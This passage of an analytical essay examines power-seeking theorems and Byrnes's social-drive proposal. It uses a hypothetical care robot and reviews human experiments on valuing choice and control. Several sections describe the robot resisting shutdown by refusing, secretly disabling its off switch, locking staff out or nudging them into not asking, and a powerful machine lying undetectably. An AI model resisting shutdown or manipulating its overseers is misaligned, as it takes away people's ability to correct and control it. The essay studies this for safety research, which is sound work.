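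The result also depends on the scores having a maximum. However long the robot expects to keep reading, its welfare score can't rise above 1, so its conduct score still matters. If the robot added up welfare over every future step but scored its conduct only once, a long enough future would outweigh any fixed amount of pride. Byrnes describes machines that judge whole plans by how well they fit a concept, which is closer to scoring with a maximum, but he does not show that the value a learner gives an outcome must have a limit.

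The third row of the table shows a weakness in the proposal. If the robot regards talking the staff out of asking as ordinary persuasion, it prefers doing so to complying unless conduct has more than 5/8 of the weight. Byrnes admits he doesn't know how to make a machine's concepts hold up in unfamiliar situations. He is less worried that the machine would remove its own desire to leave humans in control, since a plan to do so would score badly on that desire. He also accepts that a machine that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also has this desire, which matters if the machines have to compete.

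One commenter objected that a machine can satisfy this kind of preference in the wrong way. Suppose the care robot wants to be off if the staff ask it to switch off and on if they don't. It can satisfy that preference perfectly by making sure nobody asks, for instance by locking the office door. The staff want a robot that *would* switch off if they asked, and that depends on what causes the robot to act, not just on what happens. Byrnes suggested also judging what the machine was trying to do. The commenter replied that this is circular, because the machine would be searching for the best history while judging each history partly by how it searched.

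Another commenter proposed making machines averse to risk, so that they would prefer a small, certain reward to a gamble on taking control. Byrnes answered that a machine that valued the certain reward so much would also give people advice that sounded good to get it. Risk aversion would not help with the original care robot anyway, because its refusal is certain to succeed.

### Writing the past into the state

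In the original theorems, reward depends on the state, whereas guilt and pride depend on what the robot has done. The theorems can cover guilt and pride if the state includes the robot's past actions. The care robot's table already does this, because the robot can read to residents only after refusing the request. If it could also read to them before the request, the table would need two states, one for reading without guilt and one for reading after a refusal.

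Guilt of 1.5 at every step lowers the rewards for reading, tidying and waiting to −0.5, −1 and −1.3. Being off has a reward of 0, so it is now the best lasting state, and the robot complies even under average reward. The theorem's count does not change. 18 of the 24 assignments still favor refusing, but guilt gives this robot one of the 6 that favor complying.

Fading guilt also changes the symmetries. The state has to record how long ago the robot refused, so the first step of reading is a different state from the second. A robot that complies still stays in one off state, so no relabelling can match its future with that of a robot that refuses and passes through a series of reading states. Proposition 6.9 therefore no longer applies, though it would if the off states also recorded how long the robot had been off. If the guilt stops after a fixed number of steps, Theorem 6.13 still holds,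 because average reward depends only on the final states.

In Turner's pixel example, the tendency to survive disappeared once a goal could also depend on the agent's own actions. A small version of the care robot shows what that result assumes. After the request, the robot issues one of three commands at each of two steps. These commands determine its activities if it is on and have no effect if it is off.

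- If its goal can depend only on what happens, complying leads to one possible history and refusing to nine. With random, independent values for the ten histories, it refuses nine times out of ten.
- If its goal can also depend on the commands, complying leads to nine histories as well, and the chances are even.

Turner's argument is for deterministic environments, though he expected much the same result in stochastic ones. He said agents with random goals of this kind would seem to twitch at random.

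The even chances depend on the odd assumption that a robot keeps issuing commands after it is off. This makes sense for an agent that has lost its influence but is still running. But a robot that is really off issues no commands, so complying again leads to one history and refusing leads to nine, even if the robot's goal can depend on its own actions. Turner's result therefore doesn't show that caring about conduct makes a machine indifferent to shutdown.

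The same distinction helps answer an objection to Byrnes. One commenter pointed out that, according to Turner, preferences over the whole course of events lead to *more* power-seeking than preferences over final states. This is true of most such preferences, since a surviving agent can bring about many more sequences of events. But the particular preference that people remain in control throughout favors complying. As Byrnes notes, citing Rohin Shah, any behavior is optimal under some preference over the whole course of events. So to predict what a machine will do, one has to know which conduct it cares about, not just that it cares about its conduct.

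### Good conduct under extreme power

Even the right kind of pride might last only as long as people can hold the machine to account. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates this with himself as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feels ashamed, which works because he could be caught. A machine far more capable than people could find lies that nobody would ever detect. Approval would then restrain equals, who can shame one another, but not such a machine in its dealings with people.

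Suppose the care robot can refuse secretly by disabling its off switch. If it is certain to be found out and scolded, its threshold is 10/11. If the chance of discovery is one in two, the threshold falls to 7/8. If there is no chance of discovery, it falls to 4/5, because only the thanks the robot gives up then count against refusing. But if the robot feels guilt of 1.5 at every step whether or not anyone knows, it complies at every γ in all three cases.

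The optimist replies that pride can work in this second way. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, but they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character. The optimist also questions the story about lying. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it hardly bothers him. This suggests his real worry is failing to be the honest person he thinks he is. The difference matters because a ruthless machine that feared only being caught would wait until it had a very good plan.

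The pessimist doubts that pride can survive for long without contact with real people who might object. People's behaviour does deteriorate in isolation, and when they have unchecked power over others. But the optimist points out that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly humble. How power changes people should be studied through experiments as well as anecdotes. The optimist also suggests that if human pride needs occasional correction from outside, designers might be able to adjust whatever causes that need.

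But Byrnes thinks there may be a deep reason for it. If a machine keeps learning from people's reactions, it may eventually find ways to get good reactions that nobody intended. If it stops learning from them, its old reactions may no longer fit as the world and its own ideas change. The care robot could learn that seeming obedient is enough. Or it could stop learning, and take pride in obeying "the staff" long after the nursing home has new owners and different people count as staff. Byrnes leans towards continued learning, as happens in people, but finds both options uncomfortable.

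He concludes that some forms of pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but this would not happen automatically. His argument better supports the claim that pride could survive than a prediction that it would. People who act well when nobody is watching show that a brain can produce this behaviour, but none of them has been as safe from other people as the machine he has in mind would be.

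### Whether outcomes win in the end

The other debate is about whether a machine with both kinds of desire would get around its desires about conduct over time. The pessimist fears that it would. If it wants a world of pure pleasure and also wants to respect social norms, it might gradually change the norms until they permit that world. This could happen without a plan, just as human culture has changed a great deal with hardly any forethought.

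Suppose the care robot talks the staff out of asking with 25 small nudges rather than all at once. Each nudge adds 0.02 to its score for the residents' welfare and takes 0.01 off its score for conduct. If the two scores are weighted equally, each nudge slightly raises their average. By the end the scores are 0.9 and 0.75, averaging 0.825, compared with 0.7 for complying. If the robot had considered all 25 nudges as a single plan, it might have recognized manipulation, scored its conduct at 0.2 and complied.

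The optimist answers that a capable machine would look at the whole plan, and that its desires about conduct needn't be shortsighted. A machine that takes pride in respecting people should notice that it is steadily changing what they think, and should object. The pessimist calls this inconsistent, because the desires about conduct were supposed to be safe precisely because they were not about the future. The optimist responds that a machine could care about its whole life as a story that includes both acting well now and helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist answers that the two will still sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees which the machine will put first. The optimist admits this and claims only that the approach might work.

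Human behaviour might seem to support the optimist, since people feel sympathy but don't force one another into machines that simulate happiness. The pessimist suspects that humanity may still be heading towards such machines in the long run. The optimist replies that culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful machine could foresee how its values would change and protect them. This reply relies on foresight to keep the machine good, but foresight also gives the machine stronger reasons to gain control.

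Byrnes concludes that the problem is a real risk but not unsolvable in principle. His optimist's best argument is that if sympathy is overwhelmingly strong, nothing else matters, and if it is extremely weak, it does nothing, so some range in between should do some good without overriding everything else. The pessimist accepts this with reservations, but adds that it helps little if nobody knows where that range is.

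Suppose sympathy gives the care robot a reward of *s* per step for reading, and reading brings no other reward. If only the thanks and the scolding count against refusing, the robot complies as long as *s* is below 10(1 − γ)/γ. This limit is about 1.1 at γ = 0.9, about 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.999, so it approaches zero as the robot becomes more farsighted. If the robot would also feel guilt of 1.5 at every step after refusing, the limit rises by 1.5, and the robot complies at every γ as long as *s* is no more than 1.5.

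## Evidence from people

Nobody has yet built a robot that learns like a brain and is rewarded by approval, but people come close to this kind of learner. They are capable, have limited foresight and attention, and find other people's approval rewarding. Hughes, Leong and colleagues (2018), in *Wanting to like*, scanned the brains of 22 young men who believed that women elsewhere had rated their photographs, although the ratings were random. Reward areas responded to a good rating only when it seemed to come from a woman the man liked. This fits Byrnes's idea that approval matters most when it comes from someone the learner cares about, though a brain scan can't show whether the reward is inborn.

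If people tend to keep their options open, that might suggest that the theorems' conclusion holds for bounded learners too, depending on why people do it. Someone may keep an option because they have worked out that it could be useful, and any robot that plans for the future could do the same. Or they may like having options for their own sake. If they learned this liking because options were usually useful, a robot could learn it too, but if it evolved, a robot would have it only if designers put it there.

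### Paying to keep doors open

*Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) used a computer game in which players had 100 clicks to use in three rooms. Each click inside a room paid a few cents, and moving to another room used up a click without paying anything. For some players, all three doors stayed open. For others, a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and vanished after 15 clicks unless they went back and restored it.

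In the first experiment, with 157 players, all the rooms paid 3 cents a click on average, so switching rooms only lost money. Players with permanent doors switched 7.5 times on average, and those with shrinking doors switched 16.7 times. Players with permanent doors earned 8% less than they would have by staying in one room, and those with shrinking doors earned 14% less.

The players didn't know what the rooms paid, so some exploring made sense. In a second experiment, some players were therefore told that the rooms' average payoffs were equal, and others got a practice round. Both groups switched less than players without this help, but the threat of losing a door had about the same effect on all of them. Players stopped visiting their least favorite room after about 10 clicks if its door was permanent and after about 27 if the door was shrinking.

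A third experiment charged some players 3 cents for each switch, on top of the lost click, and the shrinking doors still made people switch more. A click in these rooms paid 10 cents on average, by Shin and Ariely's figures, so the charge raised the cost of switching by less than a third, although they describe it as doubling the cost.

The last experiment is the most relevant to the theorems because it let some players reopen a door that had vanished. Those players could let doors close even if they wanted to keep their future options.

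| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
| --- | --- |
| They stayed open | 6.1 |
| They vanished for good | 12.8 |
| They vanished, but players could reopen them for free | 10.4 |
| They vanished, and reopening cost 6 cents | 13.0 |
| They vanished, and reopening cost 30 cents | 12.1 |

Players who can reopen doors for free have the same options as players whose doors never close, so a measure like POWER would be equal for both. Yet players with free reopening switched significantly more. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were motivated more by avoiding the experience of loss than by protecting their freedom to choose later.

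A care robot that dislikes losing options for its own sake might resist being switched off every evening, even though it gets all its options back in the morning. A robot that valued options only for their use would not mind. But a dislike of losing options gives a robot no reason to seek new ones, so it would not by itself lead the robot to pursue ever more power.

Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, argue that keeping options open is less irrational than it looks. They had 63 students play a similar game in three casinos. The students heard rumors that one casino's machines paid less the longer a player stayed, another's paid more, and the third's paid the same. No casino's payoffs depended on how long a player stayed, but the rumors changed what the students expected. In the casino they thought was stable, the threat of losing a room raised the average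 number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The threat had a much larger effect where students expected payoffs to fall, which is where a spare room would be most useful.

So people take some account of how useful an option is. But the threat also made them switch more in the casino where they expected to gain by staying, and usefulness explains that less well.

### The price of being in charge

People also pay to make decisions themselves. Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed a game to measure how much they will pay (*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, 2014). One player, the principal, can keep the right to run a risky project or give that right to another player, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses how much effort to put in. More effort makes success more likely but costs that player more.

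In one version, a principal who keeps control earns the most by choosing a 40% chance of success, which yields an average of 116 points after the deduction for effort. If the agent takes over and chooses a chance of success of *e* percent, the principal earns 100 + 0.4*e* on average. A principal who cares only about average earnings should therefore hand over control to any agent who will choose at least 40%. Before knowing the agent's choice, the principal states the lowest *e* they would accept. A principal who insists on 60% will give up control only for an average of at least 124 points, 8 more than they could earn by keeping it, so they value being in charge at 8 points.

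The principal might also keep control just because they dislike risk. To allow for this, the experiment later offers them two lotteries with the same chances and payoffs as keeping control and handing it over, but with no control at stake. The principal states the smallest guaranteed payment they would accept instead of each lottery. If the lottery that matches handing over control is worth more to them, the difference is how much they were willing to lose to stay in charge.

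The Swiss principals in the original study valued control at 27 points on average. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020) repeated the experiment and also had pairs act jointly as principal. Individuals' results did not differ significantly from the original ones. Many pairs who communicated well and agreed easily placed almost no value on control, while pairs in conflict valued it about twice as much as individuals. The researchers sorted the pairs using their chats and a questionnaire after the game, so this doesn't show that conflict caused the difference.

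Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied why people pay for control, using 274 principals in France and Japan. In one version the agent was a person, in another it was a computer program, and in a third a program made decisions that affected a passive person's pay. If principals enjoyed power over others, they should have valued control more when it affected the passive person than when they faced only a program.

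Principals did not value control significantly more when they faced a person than when they faced only a program. The difference was about 6 points in France, which could easily be chance, and about −9 in Japan. But principals who faced only a program still valued control at 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people wanted to carry out their own decisions rather than control anyone else. They caution that power outside the laboratory also brings status and recognition, which their experiment left out.

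A wish to carry out its own decisions would give the care robot a reason to refuse when the staff want to switch it off, but no reason to make their decisions for them.

### When choosing has no use

Being in charge of a project can still be useful, so these experiments have to subtract that usefulness from the price people pay to be in charge. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp instead tried to remove the usefulness. They had each participant make ten choices between lotteries to find two that the participant liked equally. They then measured how much the participant would pay to choose between those two rather than have someone else choose. If the participant really does like both equally, choosing between them has no practical benefit.

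Among 1,422 participants, 53.8% paid to choose, 19.1% would not pay either way, and 27.1% paid to avoid choosing. Those who wanted to choose paid an average of 14% of the lottery's expected value, and those who wanted to avoid it paid 9%. Across all participants, the average was 5% in favor of choosing. Errors in matching the lotteries don't explain this result, because about half the participants chose so consistently that any remaining practical benefit was less than 1%, and they still paid an average of 5.6% to choose.

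In another version, a coin toss replaced the other person, and the average payment halved. People may therefore like having a choice partly because they dislike having another person decide. Ferreira and colleagues found no such motive in their experiment, so the motive may depend on the setting.

Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found a liking for choice in general population samples from nine countries, but it differed starkly between them. Within countries, it was stronger among people who placed more value on self-reliance. These differences suggest that experience shapes the liking, though they don't rule out that people are born with some of it.

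People may also value options for others. In *Freedom counts* (2025), 4,902 participants in ten countries compared sets of options as spectators, and an overwhelming majority attached some value to freedom for its own sake. A care robot with this kind of value could be more inclined to comply when staff want to switch it off, because being able to do so is one of their options.

Brain scans also suggest that people enjoy the prospect of choosing. Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, showed people signals that indicated whether they or the computer would make the next choice. Choosing brought no more money on average, but reward areas of the brain responded more strongly to signals that the person would choose. This response could be inborn, or learned over a lifetime in which choosing usually helped.

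Evidence from a video game is even harder to interpret. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle et al., 2023) analyzed data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players combine elements such as water and earth to make new objects. Players tended to favor objects that would let them make many others. This tendency disappeared in a version without meaningful names, where players couldn't use their knowledge of the world to guess what an object might lead to. But the goal of the game is to make new objects, so players may have sought versatile objects to achieve that goal.

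### Liking options and reasoning about them

When people pay for a useless choice, something other than its usefulness must be motivating them. The fact that people keep their options open is therefore poor evidence for the theorems. If people like having options even when they are useless, we can't tell from their behavior whether an agent without this liking would keep its options open by reasoning alone.

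The care robot could be used to test directly for a liking of choice itself. Suppose it can start reading to Anna by pressing a single button, or accept a small penalty to use a panel of three buttons that all start the same reading. The extra buttons don't help with any goal about what happens afterwards. A robot that values options only as a means will therefore press the single button, and one that accepts the penalty likes having a choice. Freundt and colleagues come close to this test, although their two lotteries are equally good only by one person's tastes.

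Testing whether reasoning is enough requires keeping options useful while removing the liking for them. Nobody can do this to a person, but designers could build two versions of the robot, one with an inborn reward for having options and one without. If both refused to switch off when refusal served their other goals, the inborn reward would not be necessary for refusal. Training further copies in a world where extra options were never useful would help show whether the remaining tendency came from a learned liking or from reasoning.

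People who dislike choosing offer a partial substitute. If those who paid to avoid a useless choice still protected clearly useful options, that would be better evidence for reasoning than anything in the door game. They might still be following a learned rule of thumb, such as "don't burn bridges".

A preference for choice as strong as the one Freundt and colleagues measured would rarely change whether the care robot complies unless the decision was already close. If the preference adds 5% to the value of the reading the robot would choose after refusing, the γ above which it refuses falls only from 0.909 to 0.905. With the 14% typical of people who pay to choose, the threshold falls to 0.898, and with the 9% aversion of those who pay not to, it rises to 0.917. These percentages come from small lotteries and may not carry over to a permanent shutdown.

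### Does humanlike learning need a drive for control?

Designers may be unable to leave this liking out. Jacob Cannell, who has written about brain-like AI, argued in an online exchange with Byrnes that humanlike learning depends on a drive for empowerment or curiosity. Empowerment roughly means how much an agent's actions affect the future.

Cannell starts from the fact that rewards are rare in the real world, unlike in a video game that keeps score. Hunger and thirst do provide rewards, but people soon satisfy them, so a brain needs another signal to guide most of its learning. Gaining influence over the future helps with almost any long-term goal, so a reward for influence gives the learner something useful to pursue before it knows what it will want. On this argument, instrumental convergence is a reason to build in a desire for power, as well as a prediction that a clever agent will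 work out that power is useful.

On this view, a baby learns to talk partly by discovering which movements change the sounds it hears. Once a child understands other people, it learns to influence them too, and Cannell sees the pursuit of status as a result. Cannell doesn't think a drive for empowerment is safe by itself, and would combine it with altruism. Cannell acknowledges that some results from Atari games and Minecraft fit a drive to gain information better than a drive for empowerment.

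Byrnes agrees that a humanlike learner needs curiosity, at least early in training, but sees no need for a separate drive for control, because a curious learner can discover that control is useful and seek it as a means. Byrnes would instead add a drive to pay attention to people, since a curious machine without one might study the colors of pebbles forever. Cannell replies that children hear so much speech that a good general learner would pick it up without such a drive.

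Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether status or control comes first. Byrnes thinks people have an inborn wish for status, which then leads them to seek control, and points out that other animals have status hierarchies too. Byrnes cites revenge as a social motive that doesn't come from calculation, since people sometimes pursue it even when it ruins everything else they want. Cannell accepts that anger at injustice is inborn, but thinks revenge is just what people plan when they are angry.

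The experiments on choice don't show why people pay for a useless choice. They might have an inborn drive for empowerment, as Cannell's view would suggest, or they might have learned that choosing usually helps. If Cannell is right, a care robot that learned as people do would begin with some desire for control, whatever social rewards its designers gave it. If Byrnes is right, the designers could leave that desire out, and the robot would seek control only when it served something else the robot wanted.

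Even the fear of death, the closest human counterpart to resisting shutdown, may be partly inborn and partly learned. Cannell argues that babies have no concept of death, and that people learn to avoid it because it would end all their influence. Byrnes largely agrees, but adds that pain gives people an inborn reason to avoid injury. The care robot has no such reason unless its designers make damage painful, and even then, switching it off need not damage it.

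### What people do with power

Having power over others can make people behave worse. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how to pay themselves and their followers. Some choices gave the leader more but left the group as a whole with less. Leaders made more of these selfish choices when they had more followers and when more such choices were available. Honest people made fewer selfish choices at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

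Experiments that merely make people *feel* powerful have held up less well. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky et al., 2006) reported that people who had just recalled having power over someone were worse at seeing another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated one of these tests with a much larger sample and found no such effect. *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing* (Ranehill et al., 2015) tested 200 people and found that an expansive posture made them feel more powerful but didn't make them take more risks, contrary to an earlier study. The experiment with leaders is also more relevant to the care robot, because it gave people real control over others' pay.

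Some people give up power willingly. George Washington resigned as commander of the American army in 1783 and later chose not to seek a third term as president. Such cases show that a human brain can prefer something else to keeping power. They don't show how common this is, because people who reach high office have usually wanted it and those who never sought power leave few records.

Giving up an office is also much less drastic than shutting down for good. Washington went home to a large estate and enjoyed the country's admiration for years, whereas the care robot is thanked for one step and then gets nothing. A person who retires is more like a robot moved from reading to tidying, so people's willingness to retire is weak evidence about how a robot would respond to permanent shutdown.

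All this evidence comes from people who were roughly as capable as those around them. The players in the door game could not rewrite its rules, and the leaders could not stop the experimenters from ending the session. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who could turn against him. We therefore can't tell how much of people's restraint comes from what they value and how much from their dependence on one another. Byrnes's pessimist raises this doubt about pride.

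The bad behavior is easier to extrapolate than the good. People who abuse small amounts of power while others can still hold them to account would probably not behave better without that accountability, but people who behave well under the same conditions might behave worse. The care robot can only refuse one request, much as an employee can, so human evidence is a better guide to its behavior than to the behavior of a machine that no group of people could overrule.
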